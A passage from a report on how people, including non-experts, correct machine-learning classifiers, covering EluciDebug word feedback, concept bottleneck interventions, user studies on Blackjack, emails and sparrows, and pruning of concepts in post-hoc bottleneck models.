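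The denominator has grown too, so every other hockey word becomes slightly less probable. If "season" also occurs four times, it falls from 0.10 to 5/55 = 0.09. To see the effect on a message that contains each word once, suppose that the folders are the same size and that in the baseball folder "goal" has a probability of 0.06 and "season" 0.20:

| | Hockey score | Baseball score | Confidence in hockey |
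|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012 | 45% |
| After the correction | 10/55 × 5/55 = 0.0165 | 0.012 | 58% |

(The table leaves out Pr(c), which is the same for both folders.) The message moves from baseball to hockey. Other messages containing "goal" also become more likely to be classified as hockey, unless they contain many of the model's other words, which each now count slightly less towards hockey.

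Without further adjustment, the correction would have less effect as the folder grew. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, "goal" would occur 40 times out of 400, and its probability would be (6 + 40)/(15 + 400) = 0.11, compared with 0.10 if the user had never adjusted it. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the smoothing terms in proportion to the real counts. The value of p for "goal" would become 60 and the sum of all the smoothing terms 150, which keeps the probability at 100/550 = 0.18. This fulfils the promise to respect feedback, but it also means that a mistaken correction keeps its full effect, however much evidence accumulates against it, unless the user undoes it.

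The program chooses the first ten words by information gain, a measure of how much a word's presence or absence helps identify the right folder. Before the study, Kulesza and colleagues found that letting the program choose up to 50 words did not improve its F1 score. Each of the ten words has one bar for hockey and one for baseball. Users can drag the bars and add or remove words. A separate panel explains how the program classified the current message, with larger type for words that had more influence and a chart comparing the sizes of the two folders.

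### Thirty minutes with ten messages

The researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people from a university and the surrounding community, none of whom had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Everyone had 30 minutes to get the program to sort messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The program started with five sorted messages on each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unsorted. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could give feedback only by putting messages in the right folder.

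People with the full program made an average of 61 changes to the word list, adding 34.5 words, removing 8.2 and adjusting the importance of words 18.3 times. Their final lists had about 36 words, including fewer than three of the original ten. They also labelled far fewer messages than the other group.

| | Words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
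| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 with all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Word feedback clearly worked better than labelling messages alone for the models that people worked with. Each action was about twice as effective, and the final F1 score was higher. Part of the difference per action might be because the labelling group made many more corrections, and the first few corrections to a poor model usually help most. But when the researchers compared the groups after the same number of actions, the labelling group never had the better models.

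The people with the full program also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the classifier (15.8 points out of 24, compared with 10.4). Participants had to explain why the classifier would put new messages, about swimming and tennis, in a particular folder. However, only the group with the full program could look at a chart of important words during the test, so some of the difference may come from reading the chart rather than from what they learned while using EluciDebug.

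Most of the advantage came from questions about words. On questions about the effect of folder size, the two groups averaged 1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation panel showed the folder sizes for every message, but most people who used it answered none of these questions correctly. They were therefore unlikely to have anticipated the popularity effect, which also depends on relative folder sizes.

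Participants with higher test scores tended to produce better models, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The researchers calculated it across both groups together, and one group had both higher scores and better models, so the correlation could arise even if understanding didn't improve anyone's corrections. The experiment also combined explanations with word controls, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

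### Why labels won when the model could use every word

After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, which is common for text classifiers. This reversed the result (last row of the table). The people who had only labelled messages now had the better models, with an average F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.87 for the other group.

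During the session, the labelling group's model was limited to ten words, which the program reselected after each label. A label could improve that selection and the counts for those ten words, but the model ignored the rest of the message. Once the model could use the whole vocabulary, each label gave it evidence about every word in the message, including many that nobody would think to add to a list. The labelling group had also supplied almost four times as many labels.

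The 0.87 shows what a model could learn using only the labels that people had given to about 47 messages alongside their work on the word list. It is slightly higher than the 0.85 that the same people achieved in the session with their word corrections included. The paper does not test that difference for significance, but the result suggests that much of the benefit of word feedback came from making up for a very short list of words. Nobody tested a model that combined the full vocabulary with the word corrections, which might have done better than either.

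The word controls also seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three people with the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56, more than the average for people with the full program. Participants could not have known that labels would improve a model more if it had a larger vocabulary. An interface that offers both kinds of feedback may need to tell people which kind would improve the model more.

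Sorting hockey from baseball also suited labelling, because there were plenty of messages and most people can tell the two sports apart quickly. The labelling group got through about six messages a minute. Word feedback has more to offer when examples are scarce or slow to judge. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's messages about hockey to go in one folder and those about their project in another. The hockey season may be over before Bob has sent enough of both for a program to learn the difference, but Alice could tell the program on the first day which words matter.

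Word feedback could also help when the available examples are misleading. If every hockey message in the training data came from the same sender, more messages from that collection would strengthen the model's reliance on the sender's name, just as more pictures of waterbirds on lakes would strengthen its reliance on water. Removing the name from the word list would correct this immediately. The experiment did not plant such a false clue, so its results provide little evidence about whether people would find one. Its 1,185 extra messages were well suited to correcting a model that lacked data.

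This kind of correction depends on people knowing which words distinguish the categories. The participants knew enough about hockey and baseball to supply 34 words each, but for the students who sorted Enron's email, choosing a word was the most common difficulty. An overseer who does not know the subject may find it easier to recognise the right folder than to say which words indicate it.

### When the features are not words

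Bar charts like these can represent any model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) point out in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, an early report on the study of pairs. In such a model, each word has one weight that applies to every message, so a person can see it and change it. They add that the predictions of neural networks are much harder to explain.

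A neural network that processes text typically converts each word into a long list of numbers and combines them with the numbers for the surrounding words, so the same word can have different effects in different sentences. This solves a problem a participant raised in 2007 by asking whether the computer could tell a "resumé" from the verb "resume". But it also leaves no single weight for "resume" that a person could reduce, and the individual numbers rarely stand for anything a person could name.

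Software can still estimate which words influenced a neural network's answer and display them, but editing the displayed words does not change the network. In the hotel review study, for example, the list of typical words belonged to a simpler imitation of BERT, so deleting a word would change only the imitation. For the correction to affect BERT, the software would have to retrain it to reduce the word's influence, and no equivalent of the smoothing formula would guarantee the size of the reduction.

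The alternative is to build a model whose features have names again, but are concepts instead of words. Much of the advice people gave in 2007 was already about concepts. They suggested looking for families of work-related words, messages from the chairman of the company, and typing errors as a sign that a message was personal. A concept such as "informal style" could express ideas like these, which a list of keywords cannot express well.

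Concepts are harder to work with than words. An EluciDebug user could type in a new word and the program would count it immediately, whereas a model usually has to learn a new concept from examples. The program could also detect the word "goal" in a message without error, but a model has to predict whether the message has an informal style, so the overseer has to check the concept's value as well as its weight.

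## Correcting the concepts behind a single prediction

Concept bottleneck models let a person correct a concept the model has misrecognised in a single picture or email. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from experiments in which software made the corrections. The gains were smaller and less certain in the few studies with human participants.

### One edit, step by step

In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage, g, predicts concepts, and the second stage, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Changing one concept can therefore change the answer.

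Suppose a model tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using three concepts. Each value runs from −1 (certainly absent) to 1 (certainly present), so the absence of a concept also counts as evidence. With invented weights, f might be:

score = 2 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 2 × (warm-coloured eyebrow)

A positive score means "Savannah". The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a plainly striped chest, but the model has missed the stripes. The person changes that one value:

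| Concept | Weight | Value before | Contribution before | Value after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Score | | | −1.2 | | 1.6 |

The edit raised the score by 2.8, which is the concept's weight (2) times the change in its value (1.4). The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability, which rises from 23% to 83% for "Savannah". The person only had to see stripes, without knowing either species. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be particularly useful in tasks like this, where people can identify a wing colour more easily than a species.

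How well a model responds to an edit depends on how its designers trained it. Koh and colleagues compared three methods: training f on the true concept values, training f on the values that g predicted, and training f and g together. Models trained on true values gained the most from corrections, since a careful person enters true values. But without corrections, the bird model trained this way identified the species correctly only 76.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the jointly trained one. A designer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate without corrections and one that gains more from them.

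### Corrections made by software

In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, software replaced the model's prediction for a concept with the true value from the data and recorded the model's new answer.

One of the models graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-step scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Correcting two concepts reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Most of the corrected values came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues saw this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that confirming this would require more careful human studies.

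The bird model also improved substantially, but only after the software corrected several groups of related concepts. It corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic. Their data gave every bird of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote, so if most crows in the collection had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them. The "true" values therefore described a typical member of the species, and the simulated expert never made a mistake about those values.

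Inserting the true concept values slightly increased the error of one X-ray model, which Koh and colleagues had trained with much more weight on predicting the final grade than on predicting the concepts. The model's internal values no longer matched the concepts closely, so a true value could make the second stage's prediction worse.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, automatic interventions using the dataset's own concept labels raised accuracy on the bird collection from 76.46% to 83.16%. They fixed 61% of the model's errors but also made 10% of its correct predictions wrong, which is about one new error for every two fixed.

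*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that works from a written caption of each picture. In its test of "human intervention", software added the concept most typical of the correct class to the caption. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the software needed the correct answer to choose the concept, and a person who knew the answer could have given it directly.

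The bottleneck itself offers some protection against spurious correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared in one type of place in training and another in testing. The concept bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50% of the test pictures, compared with 63% for a standard model, so an overseer would still have many errors to correct. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training pictures show it against many backgrounds, and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

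### Blackjack and skin lesions

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington et al., 2025) reports what the researchers describe as the first studies of people working jointly with concept bottleneck models. The larger study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, with varying computer experience. The researchers call them lay people because none played Blackjack professionally.

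Each participant played 15 games. In the last 14, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop, or surrender the hand for a smaller loss. The model's concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the measure.

Half of the participants used a model that was correct on 98.9% of the hands in its test set. The other half used a model that was correct on only 81.3%, because the aces and sevens it was trained on had a different design. Each half was divided into four groups. The first saw only the suggested move, the second also saw the concepts, the third could change the concepts with sliders, and the fourth had both sliders and saliency maps.

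Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them. They made 243 edits, about two thirds of them to the weaker model. Furby and colleagues classed 83 edits as attempts to correct an error, meaning the player moved a slider once and left it near one end of its range. The rest looked more like experiments or expressions of doubt. Players reversed 60 edits, and only 29 edits changed the suggested move.

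On moves where players edited a concept, they agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% on other moves. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on about 60 edited moves and because Furby and colleagues counted a match with any suggestion the model had made, before or after the edits, so an edited move had several chances to match and an unedited move had only one. On edited moves, players agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time, almost the same as on unedited moves. They agreed with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time, but a player can raise that figure by moving the sliders until the model suggests the move they already wanted to make.

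People who edited concepts did not play significantly more accurately than those who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). Seeing the concepts, however, significantly improved accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). With the stronger model, average accuracy was 91.0% for people who saw the concepts and 84.6% for those who did not. The model alone scored well above both figures on its test hands, so these players would probably have done better by accepting every suggestion.

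The 12 experts in the second study were doctors, consultants and trainees with knowledge of dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with the help of a model that classified 70% of the photographs correctly. Seven of the experts made 93 edits, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Those who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. All the experts used the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped them.

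The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they edited a concept and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But the experts may have edited concepts in those cases because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the Blackjack study for its groups of 13 people and for having players use sliders to give intermediate values to yes-or-no facts. Their own two experiments had 705 participants, all native English speakers from the UK recruited through Prolific. About a third had studied how AI works, in courses or on their own, but fewer than 3% built AI systems. Most were therefore non-expert overseers for the purposes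 of this report.

In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Three of the model's six concepts suggested fraud ("problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction"), and three suggested a legitimate message ("update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request"). In the other experiment, 342 people looked at three example pictures each of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, then classified birds as one or the other. The model again used six concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose these tasks for contrast, since emails are familiar but people may disagree about whether one has an operational tone, while few people know these sparrows but a striped chest is easy to see.

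The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of support. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the last could switch each concept on or off and see the answer update. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model got two of the ten wrong, for an accuracy of 80%.

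| Accuracy of final answers | No support | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three forms of support than alone, and the three forms did not differ significantly. For sparrows, the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the answer-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group, so these results don't show that the concepts made the difference.

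Most of the benefit came from items the model classified correctly. On those sparrows, people working alone were right 74% of the time and people with editable concepts 89%. On the sparrows the model misclassified, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for people working alone, a figure inferred from the overall averages. That difference was not significant. In the email task, seeing concepts helped people somewhat when the model was wrong: those who could see the concepts but not edit them correctly judged 68% of such emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

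People were more likely to edit a concept if the model had detected it wrongly. They changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where the correct answer is less clear, the figures were 22% and 9%. Accuracy was 88% on sparrows for which a person made at least one edit and 79% on the rest. On emails, editing made no significant difference (82% against 83%).

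Being able to edit concepts may also affect how people react to visible mistakes. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not edit seemed more likely to reject a correct answer when the concepts beside it contained errors, while people who could edit showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and no picture had more than two errors.

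### The people who never edited

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never changed one (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow analysis, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Most of the improvement came from pictures the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

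The people who edited chose to do so, and they may have been more motivated than those who did not. The answer-only group presumably had just as many unmotivated people, but because that group had nothing to edit, these people could not be identified and stayed in the average. Removing less motivated people from only one group tends to make that group look better, even if editing does nothing.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result because excluding people who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. Their statistical tables weaken the argument a little, because the exclusion helped in both tasks, though less for emails. The odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to working alone, rose from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails. Even after the exclusion, the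 group with editable concepts did not differ significantly from the answer-only group on emails.

Comparing the same people's answers on different pictures gives better evidence that editing helps. Among participants who edited at least once, the odds of a correct answer were nearly three times as high on sparrows whose concepts they edited as on sparrows whose concepts they left alone. General motivation cannot explain this difference, because the same people judged both sets of pictures. But they may have edited concepts for the pictures in which they could see the features most clearly, and would have classified those correctly anyway.

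Even excluding people who didn't edit, accuracy was not significantly higher with editable concepts than with view-only ones (p = 0.71). Similarly, in Blackjack, displaying the concepts helped measurably, but editing them added no detectable gain. An experiment that required one group to edit and prevented another from editing would directly test the value of editing.

Attention checks removed people unevenly from the sparrow study as well. Of the 196 people who failed one, 130 were working alone and only nine had editable concepts. If the people who passed while working alone were unusually careful, the study understates the benefit of support. The results did not change when the researchers analysed only the first 400 people, whom they had assigned entirely at random.

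### Why a correct edit can leave the answer wrong

Correcting concepts could barely improve the email model. It classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly when it detected the concepts itself, and 93% when given the correct value of every concept. The remaining errors arose because the six concepts are not enough to determine whether a message is fraudulent, so editing them cannot fix those errors. With correct concepts, the sparrow model's accuracy on its test pictures rose from 81.4% to 100%. This difference probably explains much of why editing seemed to help with birds and not with emails. An overseer would want to know how accurate a model is with correct concepts before spending time on corrections, and developers can easily measure this if they have concept labels.

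A model may also give a concept less weight than the person does. If "striped chest" had a weight of 0.3 in the invented model, the same edit would move the score only from −0.52 to −0.1, and the answer would stay "Le Conte's". Furby and colleagues suspect a mismatch like this in their studies, where people's edits mostly made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's answers. The edits didn't make the values more accurate with the stronger Blackjack model, where there was little to correct.

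Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, collected 900 sets of concepts that people had selected for pictures of birds. People tended to choose concepts that carried less information about the species than those an algorithm chose. The algorithm accounts for overlap between concepts. For example, if birds with a certain belly colour nearly always have a certain wing colour, knowing both is hardly better than knowing one. With the algorithm's choices, a model needed only 6 of 28 concepts to reach its best accuracy. A person who corrects the most striking feature may therefore be correcting one that barely affects the model's answer.

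A concept's name can also mean different things to the person and the model. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present in the test items. They agreed on 90% of the judgements for sparrows but only 74% for emails. If two people who know the definitions disagree about a quarter of the time, many of a participant's "corrections" will be differences of opinion.

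The researchers had renamed some of the sparrow concepts to make them easier to understand, but the new names could be misleading. Participants saw a concept called "crested head", described as a small tuft of feathers, but the model had learned it from labels for a brown crown. A participant who correctly saw no tuft and switched the concept off would in effect have marked the crown as not brown. The mistake might do little harm for these two species, since the researchers chose the feature because it distinguishes them. In general, though, people can only correct a concept reliably if its label describes what the model learned.

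The display can also hide the problem. The sparrow interface showed each concept as detected or not detected, while the model used a graded value. Suppose the value for "striped chest" in the invented example were 0.1. The box would correctly show the concept as detected, but the score would be 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the answer would be wrong. Raising the value to 1 would fix the answer, but clicking the box could only switch the concept off, so a person who agreed with every box would have no useful edit to make.

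Some designs weaken the effect of a correction on the model's answer. *REC-CBM* (2026) presents an essay grader that computes the grade from judgements about items on a marking scheme. To protect the grade from unreliable judgements, the model pulls every judgement towards the average, including a teacher's corrections, so even perfect corrections have less effect. *Measuring What Matters* describes a model that replaces a corrected concept with one of two learned lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the model never learned to recognise the concept, the two lists are almost identical and the correction has almost no effect.

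In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), some models could not recover their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even after software replaced every predicted concept with the true one. This is partly because information from the input can affect the answer without passing through the concepts, and a person editing the concepts cannot control that information. Models recovered better when their formula for combining concepts resembled the real relationship between the concepts and the answer.

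### When the person is unsure or wrong

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people's corrections reflect their doubts, such as whether a bird half hidden in grass has a striped belly. In the study, 89 people on Prolific each described two birds, covering 28 properties such as wing colour and beak shape. For each property, they marked the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. About half of the pictures were ones the models usually got wrong.

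Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, partly because people can easily give zero to a rare colour such as purple. A few people were very inaccurate. On average, people put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common answers. Collins and colleagues suggest that people were saving effort by marking only a few options and rounding near-certainty up to certainty. In one example, a person answered confidently about the shape of a partly hidden wing.

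The researchers then used these answers as interventions. The participants never saw a model's predictions and did not choose what to correct, so the experiment tested how models respond to human judgements rather than how people oversee a model. Some interventions fixed a wrong prediction, but others made a right prediction wrong, even when software used the correct answer to pick the properties whose correction should help most.

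Vaguer expressions of doubt raise a further problem, because they have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them. The people who first labelled the bird collection could mark a judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that the number they substituted for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically. Suppose the person using the invented sparrow model says the chest is "probably" striped. If the software converts this to 70%, the value on the scale from −1 to 1 is 0.4, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the answer becomes "Savannah". If the software converts it to 55%, the value is 0.1, the score is −0.2 and the answer stays "Le Conte's".

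Models trained only on definite labels performed worst with uncertain interventions. Training on uncertain labels helped but did not fully solve the problem with the 89 participants' answers. Letting people express doubt is still probably better than making them choose between "yes" and "no" for a feature they cannot see.

Software can also decide when to ask for a person's judgement. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that either predict a concept themselves or hand it to a person, and do the same for the final answer. Training penalises each mistake by 1, whoever makes it, and each request for help by a smaller amount, λ. The model should therefore ask for help when:

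probability that the model is wrong > probability that the person is wrong + λ

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a striped chest. The concept should go to a person who is wrong 10% of the time, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1 + 0.1, but not to one who is wrong 25% of the time, because 0.3 is less than 0.25 + 0.1. In one example from the paper, the model handed over five of the 112 bird concepts, including the pattern of the underparts, which grass partly covered. An overseer would then not have to check the whole list, which is far longer than people can handle.

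These experiments used simulated people or existing records of human labels. For the bird task, software generated fallible judgements of the concepts from the doubts that the original labellers had recorded. A model that could use these judgements in place of its own concept predictions was no more accurate than one that could not. The detectors in Koh's bird model were already correct on about 97% of the concepts, which leaves a fallible person little room to improve on them.

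Letting a person give the final answer helped more than correcting concepts, especially where the concepts were inadequate. In a collection of everyday pictures, the 16 available concepts could not separate cats from deer, so correcting them did not help. With no penalty for referring pictures to a person, the model referred about 18% of them, and the combined accuracy was 98%. Accuracy fell to about 83% when the penalty was so high that the model worked alone. But referral only works if the person knows the answer, and an overseer who doesn't can only correct the concepts.

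## Removing a concept from the whole model

Pruning a concept changes how the model treats every picture, unlike correcting the concept's value for one picture. But people can only prune concepts that a model has, and developers train most neural networks without any.

### Adding concepts to a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add concepts afterwards. A trained image network turns each picture into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns the embedding into an answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep everything except the last layer, which they replace with a concept bottleneck in three steps:

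1. They find a vector c for each concept by the method of Kim and colleagues, comparing the embeddings of 50 pictures that show the concept with those of 50 that don't.
2. They project each new picture's embedding e onto each vector. The concept's value is (e · c)/‖c‖². If embeddings had only two numbers, a picture with the embedding (0.9, 0.3) and a "cat" vector of (1, 0) would give "cat" a value of 0.9.
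3. They train a single layer of weights that computes a score for each class from the concept values. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so each class depends on a fairly short list of concepts.

The pictures in the first step can come from outside the network's training data. If the network is CLIP, no pictures are needed. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text and gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings, so its embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. On the bird collection, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy.

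Koh and colleagues had pointed out that even if some direction in a trained network predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to adjust the network's activations to change that concept alone. Pruning avoids this problem because it changes only the new weights and leaves the activations as they are.

The overseer is therefore correcting a replacement for the original model, and the replacement has to be good enough to use. A bottleneck of eight concepts nearly matched the original network at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones (0.947 against 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 general concepts to sort pictures into 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Their hybrid, which adds a second score computed directly from the embedding, brought accuracy back to 68.0%. The second score bypasses the concepts, so it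 can still use information about a concept that someone has removed.

### Taking the cat out of "keyboard"

Suppose that every keyboard in the training pictures has a cat beside it, and that the new layer has learned these invented weights:

keyboard score = 3 × (cat) + 2 × (keys) + 1 × (desk)

The model chooses the class with the highest score. Here, pruning sets the weight of "cat" to 0 for the keyboard class only. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried rescaling, which multiplies each remaining positive weight by the same factor so that the total stays the same:

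1 + (sum of pruned weights)/(sum of remaining weights) = 1 + 3/(2 + 1) = 2

The keyboard score becomes 4 × (keys) + 2 × (desk). The table shows what happens to two pictures. The first is a keyboard on a desk, with values of 0.5 for "keys" and 0.4 for "desk". The second is a cat on a beach, with a value of 0.9 for "cat".

| Picture | Highest score of another class | Original keyboard score | After pruning | After pruning and rescaling |
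|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard without a cat | 1.6 (bus) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Cat on a beach | 1.2 (beach) | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

Pruning stops the model from calling the cat a keyboard. It does nothing for the real keyboard, because "cat" was adding nothing to that score in the first place. The model misses this keyboard because it gives too little weight to keys and desks, and rescaling corrects that. (In a real model the value for an absent concept is rarely exactly zero, so pruning alone can shift the score a little.)

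Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same pattern when software pruned a concept they already knew to be spurious. They trained models for ten scenarios in which every training picture of one class also contained a particular concept, such as a dog beside each keyboard. The test pictures showed that class with a different concept, such as a cat. Pruning alone raised average accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. In the keyboard scenario, pruning "dog" lowered accuracy from 62% to 58%, and rescaling then raised it to 72%.

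### Thirty practitioners and nine faulty models

In a user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether 30 volunteers could find the right concepts themselves. The study targeted machine-learning practitioners and researchers, so its results are not evidence about non-experts.

Each volunteer edited nine models that sorted pictures into five classes. In every model, the training pictures for one class all contained something misleading, such as a cat with every keyboard or snow around every car. The volunteers saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the most positive weights for the affected class, and selected which concepts to prune. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per model. They couldn't see the effect on accuracy until they had finished all nine.

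| Treatment of the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random pruning of the same number of concepts | 60.4% |
| Pruning by the volunteers | 71.9% |
| Greedy pruning by software | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% |

The last two treatments used data that the volunteers did not have. Greedy pruning repeatedly removes, from the ten concepts, the one whose removal most improves accuracy on the new kind of picture. Fine-tuning trains the model further on such pictures. The volunteers still achieved about half the gain from fine-tuning.

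All 30 volunteers improved the nine models' average accuracy, and eight improved every model. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards, but only from 42.0% to 45.9% on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces.

The improvement on keyboards also doesn't seem to have come at the expense of other classes, as it could have if the models had simply answered "keyboard" more often. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy across all five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%. Each class had the same number of test pictures, so a ten-point gain in one class should raise overall accuracy by two points if the others stay the same.

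Dropping "cat" from a list of concepts for keyboards takes common sense rather than technical training, so people without that training might do equally well. But the instructions asked volunteers to remove concepts that might "hinder generalization", a phrase practitioners are more likely to understand. The volunteers also knew which class to inspect and that some of its concepts might be harmful. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants had no such warning and were undecided about faulty models even when they could see concept scores.

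### A replication in which pruning did harm

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated these experiments. They generally confirmed that post-hoc bottlenecks preserve accuracy and can work without labelled concepts, but could not reproduce the benefit of editing. When software pruned the concept known to be spurious, accuracy stayed at 86.4%, with or without rescaling. In their user study, participants' pruning lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly worse than pruning at random (74.1%).

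Their conference slides describe the participants only as "users", so we can't tell whether they were practitioners or lay people. The participants' choices were probably not the main problem, because greedy pruning also lowered accuracy, to 74.7%. The models may have had less to correct, since they were right 82.2% of the time before any editing, compared with 62.0% on the affected classes in the original study. Midavaine and colleagues also mention that details and code were missing from the original work, so the two sets of models may have differed in other ways.

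Furby and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people prune better than chance, but only the first found this. The evidence on pruning by hand therefore consists of one positive result from practitioners and one negative result from people of unknown background. An overseer would be wise to test a pruned model on new pictures before trusting it, which the volunteers had no chance to do.

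### Choosing what to remove and what to keep

Furby and colleagues also cite the bird study by Barker and colleagues, in which people chose the concepts that a model should use. The study recruited 30 people in the United States through Prolific, who were not necessarily bird experts. Each looked at 30 pictures of birds and ticked which of 28 concepts were relevant to identifying the species. People who saw the same picture differed in their choices by 9.6 concepts on average.

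Barker and colleagues then had a classifier identify the birds using only the concepts each person had chosen. They had trained this classifier on random subsets of concepts, so it could work with any selection. Along with the concept values, it received a list of the concepts in use. Without this list, it could not distinguish a concept the person had left out from one the bird lacked.

For every number of concepts tested, the classifier was less accurate with the concepts people chose than with concepts picked at random. People often chose general properties such as shape and bill length, but rarely the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail. Some said they had trouble understanding the concepts.

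The 30 volunteers did much better than random pruning, but their task required different knowledge. They only had to reject concepts unrelated to a keyboard. Barker's participants had to judge which properties separate one species from many others, and which ones merely repeat information the model already has. They also saw only the picture, so they could not learn what the model needed. A non-expert overseer can probably identify irrelevant concepts more reliably than the most important ones.

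### Features that come without names

The concepts in these studies had names, but overseers can also remove unnamed features if the software can show what each one responds to.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, removed concepts from neural networks that classify text. Each network had 30 learned features, each of which responded to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, the software made a word cloud of the training-text phrases that activated it most. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

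The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and ten of them answered each question. In the first experiment, a question might ask whether a cloud conveyed positive or negative sentiment in restaurant reviews, with five options from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative". The software compared the answers with the model's weights. If people considered the "love" cloud positive but the model's weights linked it to negative reviews, the feature received a low score. The workers didn't have to understand how the model worked, which makes this a better test of non-experts than the study of practitioners.

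The software disables a feature by multiplying the feature's weights by zero. It then retrains the final layer on the original data, keeping the features fixed. This retraining serves the same purpose as rescaling in a post-hoc bottleneck, because it lets the remaining features take on new weights.

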